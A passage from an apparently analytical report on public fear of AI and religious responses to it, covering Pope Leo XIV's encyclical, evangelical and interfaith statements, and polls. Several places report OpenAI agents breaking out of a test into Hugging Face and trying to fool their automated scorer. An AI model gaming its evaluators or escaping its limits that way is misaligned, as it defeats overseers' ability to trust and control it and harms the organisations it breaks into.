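Hype does not seem to be the main cause of the fear. It should most frighten the people who trust the industry most, but in polls they worry less. In Palm's survey, each additional point of agreement (on a 7-point scale) that Silicon Valley should have the freedom to innovate went with 0.17 points less concern. Democrats, who more often feel unrepresented by AI's leaders, worry more than Republicans. People also worry most about misinformation, scams and politics, whereas the chief executives' joint statement in 2023 was about extinction. And OpenAI was not the only source for the Hugging Face break-in, since the victim published its own account.

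A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Companies constantly advertise how capable their systems are, which could cause some of the fear even if they never mention a danger, because people who believe the claims but distrust the companies have good reason to be afraid. A researcher could test this by showing people only boasts about what AI can do and then measuring their concern. Hou's articles on language models come close, because they included an OpenAI announcement that compared a new model's performance with that of PhD students. People who read them became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The shift could be chance, and the other articles in the set also discussed how little anyone understands these models, but the result is no evidence that boasting frightens people.

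## The Catholic Church's argument about AI and human control

The Catholic Church doesn't sell AI systems, so it lacks the companies' motive to exaggerate how powerful the systems are. The Church's fullest statement on AI is the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), which Leo XIV (2026) signed on 15 May 2026 and published ten days later. Leo mainly fears concentrated control and the loss of personal agency, and he writes much less about machines that nobody can stop. Catholics are expected to take an encyclical seriously as teaching, but governments and companies don't have to obey it.

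### From factory wages to AI

Leo XIV signed the document on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum* (1891), the encyclical in which Leo XIII addressed the misery of industrial workers. Leo XIII argued that a worker's agreement does not make a wage just if it is too little to live on, and that a man who accepts such a wage because he has no better choice is a victim of force. He defended private property against the socialists, but also wanted workers to be free to form associations and the state to step in when they could not protect themselves.

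This reasoning applies fairly easily to AI. A nurse whose hospital installs scheduling software can click "I agree" or look for another job, so her consent is little evidence that the arrangement is fair. When Leo XIV explained his choice of name to the cardinals in May 2025, he pointed to *Rerum novarum* and said that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. Giraud's *Beyond Anti-Modernism and Techno-Optimism* traces the older papal traditions that Leo draws on.

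The Vatican tried persuasion in 2020, when its Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and an Italian minister signed it, endorsing transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. More companies and leaders of other faiths signed later. But the Rome Call has no inspectors, and a company that breaks its promise risks little more than embarrassment.

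In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova* ("Old and New"), a note on AI and human intelligence that Pope Francis had approved. Engineers usually call a system intelligent if it performs certain tasks well. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that this definition is far too narrow for people, whose intelligence also involves a body, relationships with others and a search for truth. It concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. It also expresses concern that a few powerful companies control the main uses of AI, and that software meant to help workers can leave them with fewer skills.

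### Leo's premises

Leo's case about AI comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's dignity does not depend on what the person can do.
2. AI adds to the power of those who already have it.
3. People who hand their decisions to machines get worse at judging for themselves.

So AI must be "disarmed". Governments should regulate it, many people should have a part in shaping it, and developers should sometimes slow down.

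Where Peter Is' *Leo's First Encyclical*, a summary for Catholic readers, quotes the paragraph in which Leo calls dignity a gift from God that comes before any of a person's abilities. If our worth came from our intelligence instead, a machine that outperformed us would outrank us, and a person with advanced dementia might already rank below a chatbot. Leo also warns people against treating themselves as projects to optimise. He writes that a person's error can be the start of a profound change, whereas an algorithm's error is only something to correct.

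The premise about dignity is a reason to reject the claim that machines are entitled to decide for people because they are cleverer, but not the more modest claim that people would be wise to use machines because they are more accurate. A patient with full human dignity may still prefer the software that misses fewer tumours. Leo would need a further reason to object to her choice, such as damage to doctors' judgment.

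Part of the Church's argument is a fear of concentrated control. According to Slovenske novice's *Kaj prinaša novi dokument papeža Leona XIV., o katerem govori ves svet?*, a Slovenian newspaper report, Leo thinks technology is not evil in itself but is never neutral, because it takes on the character of the people who design, finance, regulate and use it. The main drivers of AI are private companies, often multinational, with more resources than many governments. At the other end are millions of people who label data and moderate content for poor pay, and children who mine the materials for the hardware.

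Leo adds that those who own the technology can shape what everyone else believes. He cites the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that the ideal subjects of a totalitarian regime were people who no longer distinguished fact from fiction. Democracy needs citizens who care whether something is true, so a company that profits from blurring fact and fiction would harm democracy as well as its own users.

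Evidence could count against this premise. Some companies publish models that anyone can download, and a village clinic with a chatbot and no doctor may gain more from AI than a city hospital. Leo accepts that technology can heal and educate. But better health does not necessarily give the villagers more power. If the clinic comes to depend on one company's chatbot, the company can raise the price or withdraw the service, and the villagers can do little about it.

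The premise about judgment concerns personal agency. Pope Francis had made the same point to G7 leaders in June 2024, warning that people would have no hope if they lost the ability to decide about their own lives and had to depend on the choices of machines. Polls show that many people share this worry, but not that it is coming true. Using a machine for a task doesn't always mean giving up the decision, since people who use calculators instead of mental arithmetic still decide for themselves what to buy.

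The premise is more plausible for decisions that take practice. A judge who follows a computer's risk score in parole cases for ten years may lose the habit of asking what the score leaves out, and would then be slower to notice when the software went wrong. In this way, a loss of personal agency can make people more likely to lose control of machines.

### Babel and the "more moral AI"

Leo opens the encyclical with a choice between two building projects from the Bible. In Genesis, people who share one language start a tower at Babel to reach heaven, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, the people of Jerusalem rebuild their city's ruined walls together, with different groups working on different stretches. Leo writes that the first choice is between Babel and Jerusalem, not between accepting and rejecting technology. He objects to building out of pride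 and to a single plan for everyone.

The Catholic Church argues that a "more moral AI" is not enough if a few people define its morality. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to be honest, patient and kind to all 500 million of its users. The company's staff would still have decided what an honest answer about abortion or a border war looks like, and they could change it overnight. Users who disagreed would have no say in this. The company would have solved the problem of losing control of AI, since the chatbot does exactly what its makers want, but a few people would still hold that control.

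Anthropic has asked religious thinkers for help with such questions. One of them told Scientific American that the company's staff had said the questions had become "too big for us". The advice may well improve Claude's answers, but Anthropic chooses whom to ask and whether to listen, so Leo's objection would still apply.

Critics could raise the same objection against the Church, whose moral teaching also comes from a small group of men. Leo could reply that these men claim to pass on moral truth rather than invent it, and that people can leave a church more easily than they can avoid software that their bank, school and employer all use. Non-Catholics will probably find the second reply more convincing. Catholic social teaching also includes subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should leave to smaller ones what the smaller ones can do for themselves. Applied to AI, it would suggest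 that a school district, not the supplier, should decide how a tutoring chatbot handles disputed history.

### What "disarming" AI would involve

When Leo calls for "disarming" AI, he means freeing it from the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern", as quoted in Scientific American. Some headlines made him sound more hostile. The Associated Press titled its report on the launch *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death.’* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026), which reads like a verdict on the whole technology. The theologian Massaro (2026), in *A.I. and the human person*, finds Leo's judgments measured, and Semafor's *Pope calls for ‘disarming’ of AI in first encyclical* (2026) cites the New York Times' view that he is trying to shape AI's future more than to undermine it.

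Leo's more concrete demands include independent audits, transparent algorithms, fair access to data and ways to appeal against a machine's decision. A right of appeal would let someone whose bank uses AI to refuse a loan argue the case with a person. Leo also writes that "the pursuit of greater profits cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs". He denounces autonomous weapons and holds that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable.

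The encyclical gives little space to machines that escape human control. None of its headings mentions superintelligence or runaway systems. The chapter on AI, "Technology and Dominance", covers digital power, responsibility and governance, along with transhumanism and posthumanism, two movements that hope to enhance human beings or move beyond them. The closest topic in the encyclical is autonomous weapons, but there people hand the decision to kill to a machine rather than having it taken from them.

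*Antiqua et Nova* was more direct. It mentioned researchers' fears that AI could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity and said the danger demanded serious attention, though it too did so while discussing weapons.

Leo could not have known about the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two months after he signed. His view of what AI is may also have played a part. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he writes that artificial intelligences do not understand, and someone who agrees might wrongly conclude that machines cannot rebel. OpenAI's agents did not need understanding in Leo's sense to break out of a test. His remedies would still help somewhat, because an auditor who can inspect an AI system for unfairness could also check whether it stays within its limits, given the skill and the access.

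### Theology, vagueness and the cost of delay

Only the premise about dignity depends on God, since the other two are claims about companies and habits. Many people accept equal dignity on other grounds, and the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights affirms it without mentioning God. Anthropic did not need Leo's theology to agree with the Vatican that AI companies should not govern the technology alone. Wagman (2026), in an opinion piece, stresses how unusual this agreement between Silicon Valley and the Vatican is.

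Theology matters more when the question is what separates people from machines. Some philosophers base dignity on the ability to reason and to direct one's own life. On that view, a capable enough machine could have dignity too, and a person who had lost her reason might have less. Leo's account avoids both conclusions. A secular reader who also wants to avoid them needs another basis for dignity that includes every human being and no machine, which is hard to find without simply declaring that humans are special.

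Bishop Robert Barron, writing for Fox News, fears that the label "AI encyclical" will lead people to overlook the theology, as happened with *Humanae vitae* (1968), which most people remember only as the birth-control encyclical.

Other critics say the encyclical is too vague to enforce. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, objects that Leo does not distinguish generative AI from other kinds. A program that plays chess, a tool that makes videos and a military system raise very different moral questions, and a law that treated them alike would be too harsh on the chess program or too lenient on the military system. Commonweal's review also says the encyclical does not mention companies that train generative AI on artists' work without paying or crediting them.

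Defenders can reply that an encyclical gives principles and leaves the drafting to legislators. *Rerum novarum* did not specify a wage either, but it gave Catholic trade unions and politicians a basis for their arguments. This reply is fair for audits and appeals, which lawmakers know how to write into rules, but weaker for slowing AI down. Unless someone says which systems should slow, for how long and who decides, a company can praise the principle and carry on as before, much as a signatory of the Rome Call can.

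Slowing down can also do harm. Suppose AI could help researchers find a drug that saves 50,000 lives a year. If a slowdown delayed the drug by six months, about 25,000 people would die who could have lived. This is a strong argument for exempting medical research from a slowdown, but a much weaker one for speeding up systems that write advertisements or choose military targets. Leo, who praises technology that heals, could accept a medical exemption without giving up any of his premises.

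The argument about national advantage is harder for Leo to answer. If one country slowed down alone, a less scrupulous rival could take the lead, and control of AI might become even more concentrated. Leo rejects the supposed realism that treats war as inevitable, and he calls for diplomacy and stronger international institutions. This supports slowing down together, but it gives a government little guidance on what to do while a rival refuses to negotiate or signs an agreement that nobody can verify. Amodei's plan has the same limit, since its agreements with authoritarian states go only as far as anyone can verify compliance.

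### Anthropic at the Vatican

Leo presented the encyclical in the Vatican's Synod Hall alongside Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research into how AI models work internally. The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* reports that no leader of a major AI company had previously argued on such a prominent platform that AI's development cannot be left to the companies. Olah conceded that the companies' incentives "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" and said that critics outside those incentives are enormously important (Olah, 2026).

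This is useful testimony for Leo's premise about power because it came from someone whose company benefits from the present arrangement. But Olah asked for less than Leo did. Catholic World Report's *Anthropic co-founder points to 3 ethical challenges of AI* quotes him inviting religious communities, scholars and governments to look closely and "push events in a better direction". Critics can do that without having the power to stop a product.

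Some Catholics and technology specialists disliked the arrangement. Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026) cites Brian Green, a technology ethicist, who saw a "scattering of unease" about how the Vatican planned to release the text, not about the text itself. A company that shares a stage with the pope gains some of his moral standing, whatever its co-founder says there.

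National Catholic Reporter gives a mixed account of Anthropic's record. The company has supported national standards for transparency and testing, and Amodei lobbied against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In February 2025, Anthropic delayed a new version of Claude after trials indicated that terrorists could use it to develop biological weapons. But the company also agreed to the largest proposed copyright settlement in American history, and the Pentagon reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Both are awkward given the launch of an encyclical that calls for AI to be disarmed and, according to Commonweal, leaves out unpaid artists. Slovenske novice also reports a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's refusal to allow unlimited military and surveillance use.

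Meta, Google and Amazon also sought access and endorsement before Leo wrote his encyclical, during a "Vatican lobbying season" of several months, according to a Politico report cited in Saunders's *Anthropic Wrote the Papal Encyclical*. Despite his title, Saunders does not think that Anthropic wrote the text. His evidence is the invitation to Olah, traces of Olah's research vocabulary in the encyclical and a Washington Post article that described echoes of Anthropic in it. He admits that this is too little to prove authorship. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence in any case, since anyone who reads up on how AI models work will pick up the terms researchers use.

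The passage on machine understanding is evidence against Saunders' title. Anthropic treats it as an open question whether AI systems could be conscious, and Olah spoke of their "internal states" at the launch. Leo took the opposite view, so if a company lobbied him to leave the question open, it failed. A firm that thought its models might suffer would have a reason to limit what people do to them, and Leo's account of dignity gives no such reason. Gizmodo's writer thinks machine consciousness very unlikely and suspects that Anthropic's interest in the welfare of its models is partly marketing. He still sees moral value in treating chatbots with respect, because it preserves our humanity. Leo could agree with that without changing his mind about machines.

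On 16 May, the day after he signed the encyclical, Leo approved a commission on AI to continue the work. It brings together several Vatican departments under Cardinal Michael Czerny and has no authority over AI companies. But the Church runs schools and hospitals in many countries, and it could try out Leo's demands there first, for example by letting every patient appeal to a person when software helps decide on treatment.

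### Does the public agree with the pope?

Many Americans hold views close to Leo's, though the pollsters did not mention him. In Quinnipiac's polls, more of them feared people misusing AI than AI agents acting on their own, which matches the encyclical's emphasis. A large majority also wanted independent safety standards.

This agreement isn't evidence that he influenced public opinion, because concern about AI was already widespread before he published the encyclical, and Americans' expectations of harm in their daily lives barely changed between March and September. The encyclical may still have changed the minds of some Catholics, who are a minority in the United States, or given people who already distrusted the companies a better argument. To find out, a pollster would have to compare Catholics' answers from before May with later ones and ask whether they had heard of the encyclical.

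## Evangelical, end-times and other religious responses

Protestants have no pope, so anyone who wants to know what American evangelicals think about AI has to piece it together from open letters, conference resolutions and sermons. Religious people of many faiths tend to speak about AI in one of three ways, and the advice that follows differs:

- *Stewardship* means that humans answer to God for what they make and how they use it. People who speak this way want companies to build AI carefully and governments to hold them responsible for harm.
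- *Idolatry* means trusting or worshipping a made thing as if it were God. The advice is to withhold that trust, for instance by never asking a chatbot what God wants.
- *End-times prophecy* treats AI as a sign that the events foretold in Revelation, the last book of the Bible, are close. The advice is to repent, get ready and warn others.

### Stewards and idols

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, has mostly discussed AI in terms of stewardship. Its policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), published a 12-article statement on AI in 2019 and told Christians not to fear the future, according to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*. In 2023 the convention passed a resolution calling on governments and companies to develop and regulate the technology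 with great care. Baptist Press' *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings* describes this as the first statement on AI by any denomination. Southern Baptist leaders issued the Brentwood Statement on the use of AI in ministry in 2026.

If humans answer for what they make, as stewardship holds, then OpenAI fairly clearly can't legally excuse the Hugging Face break-in by pointing out that nobody told the agents to do it.

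The charge of idolatry is aimed more at the people who worship AI than at AI itself. The Bible's idols have mouths but cannot speak, and the harm comes from people bowing to them anyway. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* quotes a passage of *Antiqua et Nova* in which the Vatican warned that AI may be a more seductive idol than the old ones because it at least seems to speak. The charge fits a woman who can't write to her sister without a chatbot much better than it fits AI agents that break into a company, so it is mainly a warning about losing personal agency.

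Alabama's Baptists adopted a resolution on AI at their annual meeting on 17–18 November 2026 (The Alabama Baptist, *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions*, 2026). According to Yaffee's *‘No machine bears the image of God’* (2026), their state mission board's message is that AI is a tool and does not supersede faith in God or the Bible.

### What the leaders have asked for

On 21 May 2025 two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent an open letter to President Trump. Moore had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration. Fox News counted 18 signatories at the time.

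The signatories of a joint appeal to Trump asked him to set up an advisory council, including people of faith, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They wanted the country to develop tools that cure diseases quickly, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also wrote that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down and that America must win the race. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025).

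The signatories told Trump both that there was no alternative to winning and that victory must not come at any cost. These wishes would conflict if the fastest way to win were a machine that nobody could control, and Trump would then have to choose. An advisory council could point out the problem but could not stop a company from building the machine. Still, the letter departed from White House policy. Perrigo notes that Trump's AI adviser at the time, David Sacks, had warned that regulation would threaten America's lead, and that many on his team dismissed the danger of AI escaping human control.

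Moore also objected to who was making the decisions. He told the news agency AFP that it was "very perilous when individuals assume for themselves godlike powers" and decide for everyone else (Business Report, 2025). Here the language of idolatry expresses a fear of concentrated control, with executives as the false gods.

Other religious leaders have asked Congress not to stop states from regulating AI. On 23 June 2025 the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, wrote to the leaders of Congress to oppose a ten-year federal moratorium on state regulation. The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. When a similar measure seemed likely to enter the annual defence bill, 43 faith leaders wrote to Congress on 24 November to oppose pre-emption, in which a federal law stops states from applying their own rules. MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI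 Law Preemption* names evangelical, Mormon and Jewish groups among those behind the letter, and more than a dozen signatories were rabbis. The signatories accepted the need for a strong federal framework, but feared that excluding the states would leave most decisions to the technology companies.

The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), whose president signed the November letter, spent much of its effort in 2025 on harms that parents already knew about. It welcomed a law that requires websites to remove sexual images published without consent, and it joined other religious groups in asking Congress to stop chatbots from reinforcing self-harm and addiction. Legislators can act on these stewardship demands without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

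The NAE's president, Walter Kim, also signed a joint statement by Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome on 23 October 2025 that called for AI to stay under human control (Christian Daily, *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*). Their five principles were accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. A second summit in Athens in 2026 reaffirmed these principles and launched Moral Compass, a programme to train clergy and develop ways to measure AI systems against religious values (National Association of Evangelicals, *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*). Kim (2026) wrote in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, "We must shape AI before it shapes us."

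The activity continued through 2026:

- In April, faith leaders asked Congress to limit AI weapons, as Axios' *Faith leaders urge Congress to limit AI weapons* (2026) reported.
- In August, the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit on AI.
- In October, the NAE issued a policy statement on AI. Mint mentions both this and the Presbyterian summit in a Wall Street Journal column that it republished.

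Like most voters, the National Council of Churches was concerned about AI but put other issues first. The council brings together 37 American denominations with about 30 million people. When its governing board met in Philadelphia from 12 to 16 October, it adopted four statements, on religious freedom, the death penalty, Cuba and voting rights. AI was discussed at a breakfast, and a longer meeting was planned for early 2027, according to Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026).

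### The pastor who does not want to slow down

Joseph Hutchinson, 74, preaches to about 150 people at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. He warned them that "AI wants to be God" in a sermon that began with Revelation. He told Wall Street Journal columnist Tim Higgins that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had never heard as much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy, as about AI.

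Revelation describes an image that can speak and has people killed if they refuse to worship it, and a time when nobody can buy or sell without a mark. Readers who expect these events to happen literally can easily fit talking machines and mass surveillance into the prophecy. Hutchinson linked AI's surveillance powers to the apocalypse, but he also hopes AI will find cures for illnesses, and he agrees with Trump that America shouldn't slow down and risk letting China get ahead.

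There is nothing illogical about this. To want AI restrained, a person has to believe more than that it is dangerous:

1. The danger threatens her or people she cares about.
2. Somebody could prevent it.
3. Preventing it would not bring about something worse.

Hutchinson has reasons to doubt all of these except his concern for other people. He expects the rapture, in which Christ takes believers out of the world, and says that what is coming "doesn't scare me". If Revelation foretells what will happen, no law can prevent it, though he did not make that argument to Higgins. He also thinks a slowdown could give China the lead.

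The argument about China probably matters more here than the prophecy. Hutchinson worries about people who aren't ready, and a slowdown would give them more time. The New Testament explains God's delay as patience, so that more people can repent. A pastor could therefore preach the same sermon and favour slowing down. Jones (2025) comes close to this position in *God, Humanity and AI*. He warns that future AI systems could lead people astray like the figures of apocalyptic prophecy, and he wants licensing, safety standards and liability for AI companies.

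Amodei, who is alarmed about AI but opposes a full pause, shows that the same reasoning doesn't require theology. One pastor and one chief executive can't show how common this combination is. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people whether they believe the end times are near and whether they want AI slowed.

Alarming news may also affect Hutchinson's congregation differently from a secular audience. He told Higgins that the more doom people hear, the more they say "the preacher must have been right". A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might persuade a secular voter that the industry needs inspectors, while a believer might see it as confirming what she already expected. The congregation's anxiety is no evidence that losing control makes people religious, because its members were already churchgoers, and the best test of that idea did not support it.

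### Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist and Sikh positions

Few religions have one body that can speak for all their members. Richardson (2026), in *AI Innovation and Human Dignity*, surveys 11 kinds of religious response for the G20 Interfaith Forum, which brings religious views to the G20 group of large economies. She notes that some traditions have issued no formal statement, so for these she relies on individual scholars.

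Jewish thinkers, like many Christians, begin from the belief that God made humans in his image. David Zvi Kalman, who studies Judaism and technology, thinks the most distinctive Jewish contribution will come from practice. On the Sabbath, observant Jews already limit technology that they use the rest of the week, and each community settles the details for itself. This is a tested way of protecting personal agency, since a family that switches everything off one day a week learns whether it can still manage, but it offers much less protection against machines that other people choose to use.

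Muslim writers differ in how wary they are of AI. Yaqub Chaudhary wants to preserve a right to refuse it, for whole communities as well as individuals. The collective right would be harder to exercise, since a neighbourhood can't easily refuse the software its only bank uses. Chaudhary also warns against machines that people come close to worshipping. The journalist Mayssoun Olabi thinks the main question is how people use AI, as it was with earlier technologies that Muslims first resisted. But she warns against asking it for religious rulings, because it lacks deep scholarship and cannot reliably tell error from truth.

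*Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, an Indian opinion piece published by ABP Live, bases a Hindu argument about AI on the Gayatri Mantra, a prayer for an enlightened intellect. It follows Shriram Sharma Acharya, founder of the All World Gayatri Pariwar movement, who said that science gives power and spirituality gives direction. The piece argues that a few companies or countries should not monopolise AI, that rival states should cooperate on the risk of disaster before they settle their other disputes, and that India should convene an interfaith dialogue on these dangers. Richardson instead takes the declarations of India's 2026 AI Impact Summit as her main Hindu source. They are a weaker guide to Hindu views, because the government that hosted the summit also represents around 200 million Muslims.

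Buddhists tend to worry about what AI does to the mind, including that it will capture people's attention and shape how children think. In October 2025 the Dalai Lama gathered more than 120 academics, scientists and policymakers to discuss minds and AI. According to Richardson, Western-influenced Buddhists put more weight on catastrophic risk, which they see as amplified greed and ignorance, while some Eastern Buddhists welcome robot monks.

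The strictest rule comes from the Sikhs' central governing body. It has issued a worldwide ban on using generative AI to depict the Sikh gurus or sacred texts, according to *Resilience, Religion and Robots* (Fenton and Shannahan, 2026), a Coventry University study of faith communities in Britain.

Fenton and Shannahan interviewed 28 religious leaders from six faiths for about an hour each, and both independently coded the transcripts. Most interviewees accepted AI for minutes, letters and posters. They were much more uneasy about using it for sermons and prayers, partly because chatbots invent answers that contradict established teaching. Almost all distrusted the big technology companies, and many feared a repeat of social media, where regulation came years after the harm.

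The study can't show how afraid British believers are of losing control of machines. Fenton and Shannahan chose people who already knew something about AI, found many of them through their own contacts, and asked about present uses instead of speculative ones. It is still notable that leaders from very different traditions were almost unanimous in their distrust, and that they distrusted the companies' motives more than the machines.

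### Interfaith work and its sponsors

Richardson ends a draft paper of 9 May 2026 by recommending that religious communities teach people to use AI responsibly and develop tests of how well AI models represent each faith. The paper also calls on governments to refuse to treat AI systems as legal persons, ban autonomous weapons, set international standards, and require companies to show that their products are safe for children.

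Refusing AI legal personhood would keep responsibility with the companies. Elizabeta Kitanovic, an Eastern Orthodox theologian who contributed to the paper, gives a religious reason for refusing it. She argues that a machine has no conscience and cannot repent, so it cannot answer for a decision that affects a human life.

None of the recommendations deals directly with systems that people cannot stop. That changed on 17 October, when Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, told the forum's meeting in Salt Lake City that the Hugging Face break-in showed why AI needs a moral compass. Church News' *Elder Gong proposes a new test for AI* (2026) reports that he proposed "Humanity's First Exam", a test of whether AI models are trustworthy. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Gong already works with a consortium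 of researchers from six religious universities, whose first studies found systematic religious bias in AI models.

An exam is a good way to find such bias, because the bias appears in the answers. It is less suited to preventing another break-in, because OpenAI's agents had been trying to fool their automated scorer. A system that does this could get a perfect score on an ethics exam without behaving any better outside it.

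The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, was involved in much of this religious activity. It hosts the evangelical letter to Trump, and its staff sent the letter to journalists. It gives grants to religious groups and has convened faith leaders in the United States, the Vatican, Kenya, Nigeria and India. William Jones, who wrote *God, Humanity and AI*, runs its religion programme and was one of the three lead writers of Richardson's paper.

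The religious letters and papers are not entirely independent of one another, so their agreement about uncontrollable machines is weaker evidence of a spontaneous religious consensus than it first appears. These connections don't make the religious leaders insincere. The Southern Baptists and the Vatican were both working on AI ethics by 2020, and churches often work with secular campaigners who share a goal.

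### Building a god

Technologists use religious language too, and some of it sounds to believers like a rival faith. Jones cites Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who founded a church to worship superintelligence, and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who said "We will create God in our own image." Perrigo reports that Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist at OpenAI, encouraged colleagues to chant "feel the AGI" at company gatherings. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task at least as well as a human expert.)

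*Building God, Fearing Doom* (Woodward, 2026) describes people in Silicon Valley who promise salvation through AI, which they think could cure disease and even overcome death, and others who warn that the same advances could end civilisation.

The most extreme examples come from Levandowski and Johnson, neither of whom runs a leading AI company. Jones also mentions Amodei's phrase "machines of loving grace", which sounds like theology but comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan. Jones admits that this pseudo-religion sounds fringe, but argues that in Silicon Valley "that fringe is king". That claim is hard to verify because nobody has surveyed AI engineers about whether they think they are building a god.

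Believers have several reasons to find talk about advanced AI disturbing. Higgins points out that Bible readers know well the story of a creature that is made in its creator's image and then rebels, except that with AI, humans are the creator. Some believers consider it blasphemous for people to create a new kind of consciousness. Jones adds that a promise to conquer death through technology offers salvation without God.

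His most serious point is about what happens to humans once they lose their special status. He cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who is open to a "successor species" replacing humanity. Someone who believes that God made humans in his image has a reason to rule this out in advance. She may not trust a company to keep AI under human control if she suspects that some of its engineers would not mind losing that control. A secular person could have the same worry.

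Religious language also draws attention to concentrated control of AI. Higgins writes that some believers see hubris in executives who expect AI to make them very rich and who suggest that it is safe only in their hands.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has objected to some of this language. After the New York Times reported that Anthropic had lobbied the Vatican, without success, to change its view on whether AI could be conscious, he wrote on X that giving AI models "religious force" was a real safety issue. Altman has a commercial reason to embarrass a competitor, but his point is sound, because a person who thinks a chatbot is holy will be slow to correct it.

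Faith can also make people less afraid of superintelligence. David Watts, a biophysicist who spoke to Evangelicals Now, calls the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on a materialist worldview. He adds that robots run on electricity and humans do not, and that rival superintelligent factions would probably destroy one another. These arguments are not very reassuring, because modern hospitals and water supplies also depend on electricity, and a war between machines could be dreadful for the people caught in it. John Wyatt, a research scientist, was more careful. He thought talk of human extinction seemed overblown, but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems.

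### Do believers share their leaders' worries?

Two American surveys from late 2025 compared religious groups, though both asked about AI's effect on religion and neither about losing control of machines.

Pathway's *Most pastors wary of AI interpreting Scripture, but still use technology* (2026) reports a study of just over 1,500 adults and 442 Protestant pastors by the Christian research firm Barna and the technology company Gloo. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI’s Impact on Christianity, Study Finds* reports an online poll of 1,200 Protestant churchgoers by Lifeway Research.

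| Group | Subject of concern | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Protestant pastors | AI interpreting Scripture | 94% |
| Practising Christians | AI interpreting Scripture | 83% |
| Non-practising Christians | AI interpreting Scripture | 77% |
| All US adults | AI interpreting Scripture | 74% |
| Churchgoers with evangelical beliefs | AI's influence on Christianity | 67% |
| Churchgoers without evangelical beliefs | AI's influence on Christianity | 55% |

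Concern rises with religious commitment, but it is surprisingly high, at 74%, among all adults. Many of them seldom read the Bible and have little reason to care how a chatbot interprets it, so their answers probably reflect general unease about AI or a tendency to agree with survey statements.

In Lifeway's poll, 26% of weekly churchgoers and 31% of those who attended one to three times a month were unconcerned. Sampling error could account for much of that gap. The 12-point difference between evangelical and other churchgoers is too large to be mostly sampling error if the two groups were about equal in size. Among Baptists, 62% were concerned, compared with 48% of Methodists.

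On AI in general, as the survey by Palm and colleagues suggested, religion seems to matter little.

Church members appear more relaxed than their leaders about giving AI religious authority, so preachers who warn against idolatry may be warning members of their own congregations. In Barna's study, 26% of practising Christians trusted AI to decide which interpretation of a disputed passage is best, whereas 10% of pastors wanted it to say which is correct. The Lion's *The dangers are not innate to AI itself* cites another Barna finding, that 48% of respondents would let AI help with their spiritual growth.

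How well a statement represents church members depends partly on who adopted it. Delegates from local churches voted on the Alabama resolution, so it has a better claim than most to speak for members. The National Association of Evangelicals has around 40 member denominations and a constituency of millions, according to its *Evangelicals Magazine* (2026), but those millions did not vote on its policies.

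Open letters are the weakest evidence of what evangelicals as a whole think. The letter to Trump now has 32 signatories, who range from the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, to a retired English vicar and a man who describes himself as "Christian and father". After its 2019 statement, the Southern Baptists' Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) said that its drafters were "not claiming to speak for all evangelicals".

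Churchgoers are split on whether they want to hear about AI from their pastors. In Lifeway's poll, 42% would value a sermon applying biblical principles to AI and 43% would not. About half of those under 50 would, compared with a third of those 65 or older.

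## How politicians argue about control of AI

Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, two of the evangelical leaders who spoke up about AI in 2025, signed a call that October to prohibit superintelligence. So did Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to President Trump, and Meghan Markle, the Duchess of Sussex. Such wide agreement is rare in American politics. Politicians mostly make four arguments about control of AI: machines may escape human control, a few billionaires have too much power over the technology, slowing down would let China take the lead, and communities should decide what companies build near them. Many politicians make more than one.

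### Machines that escape

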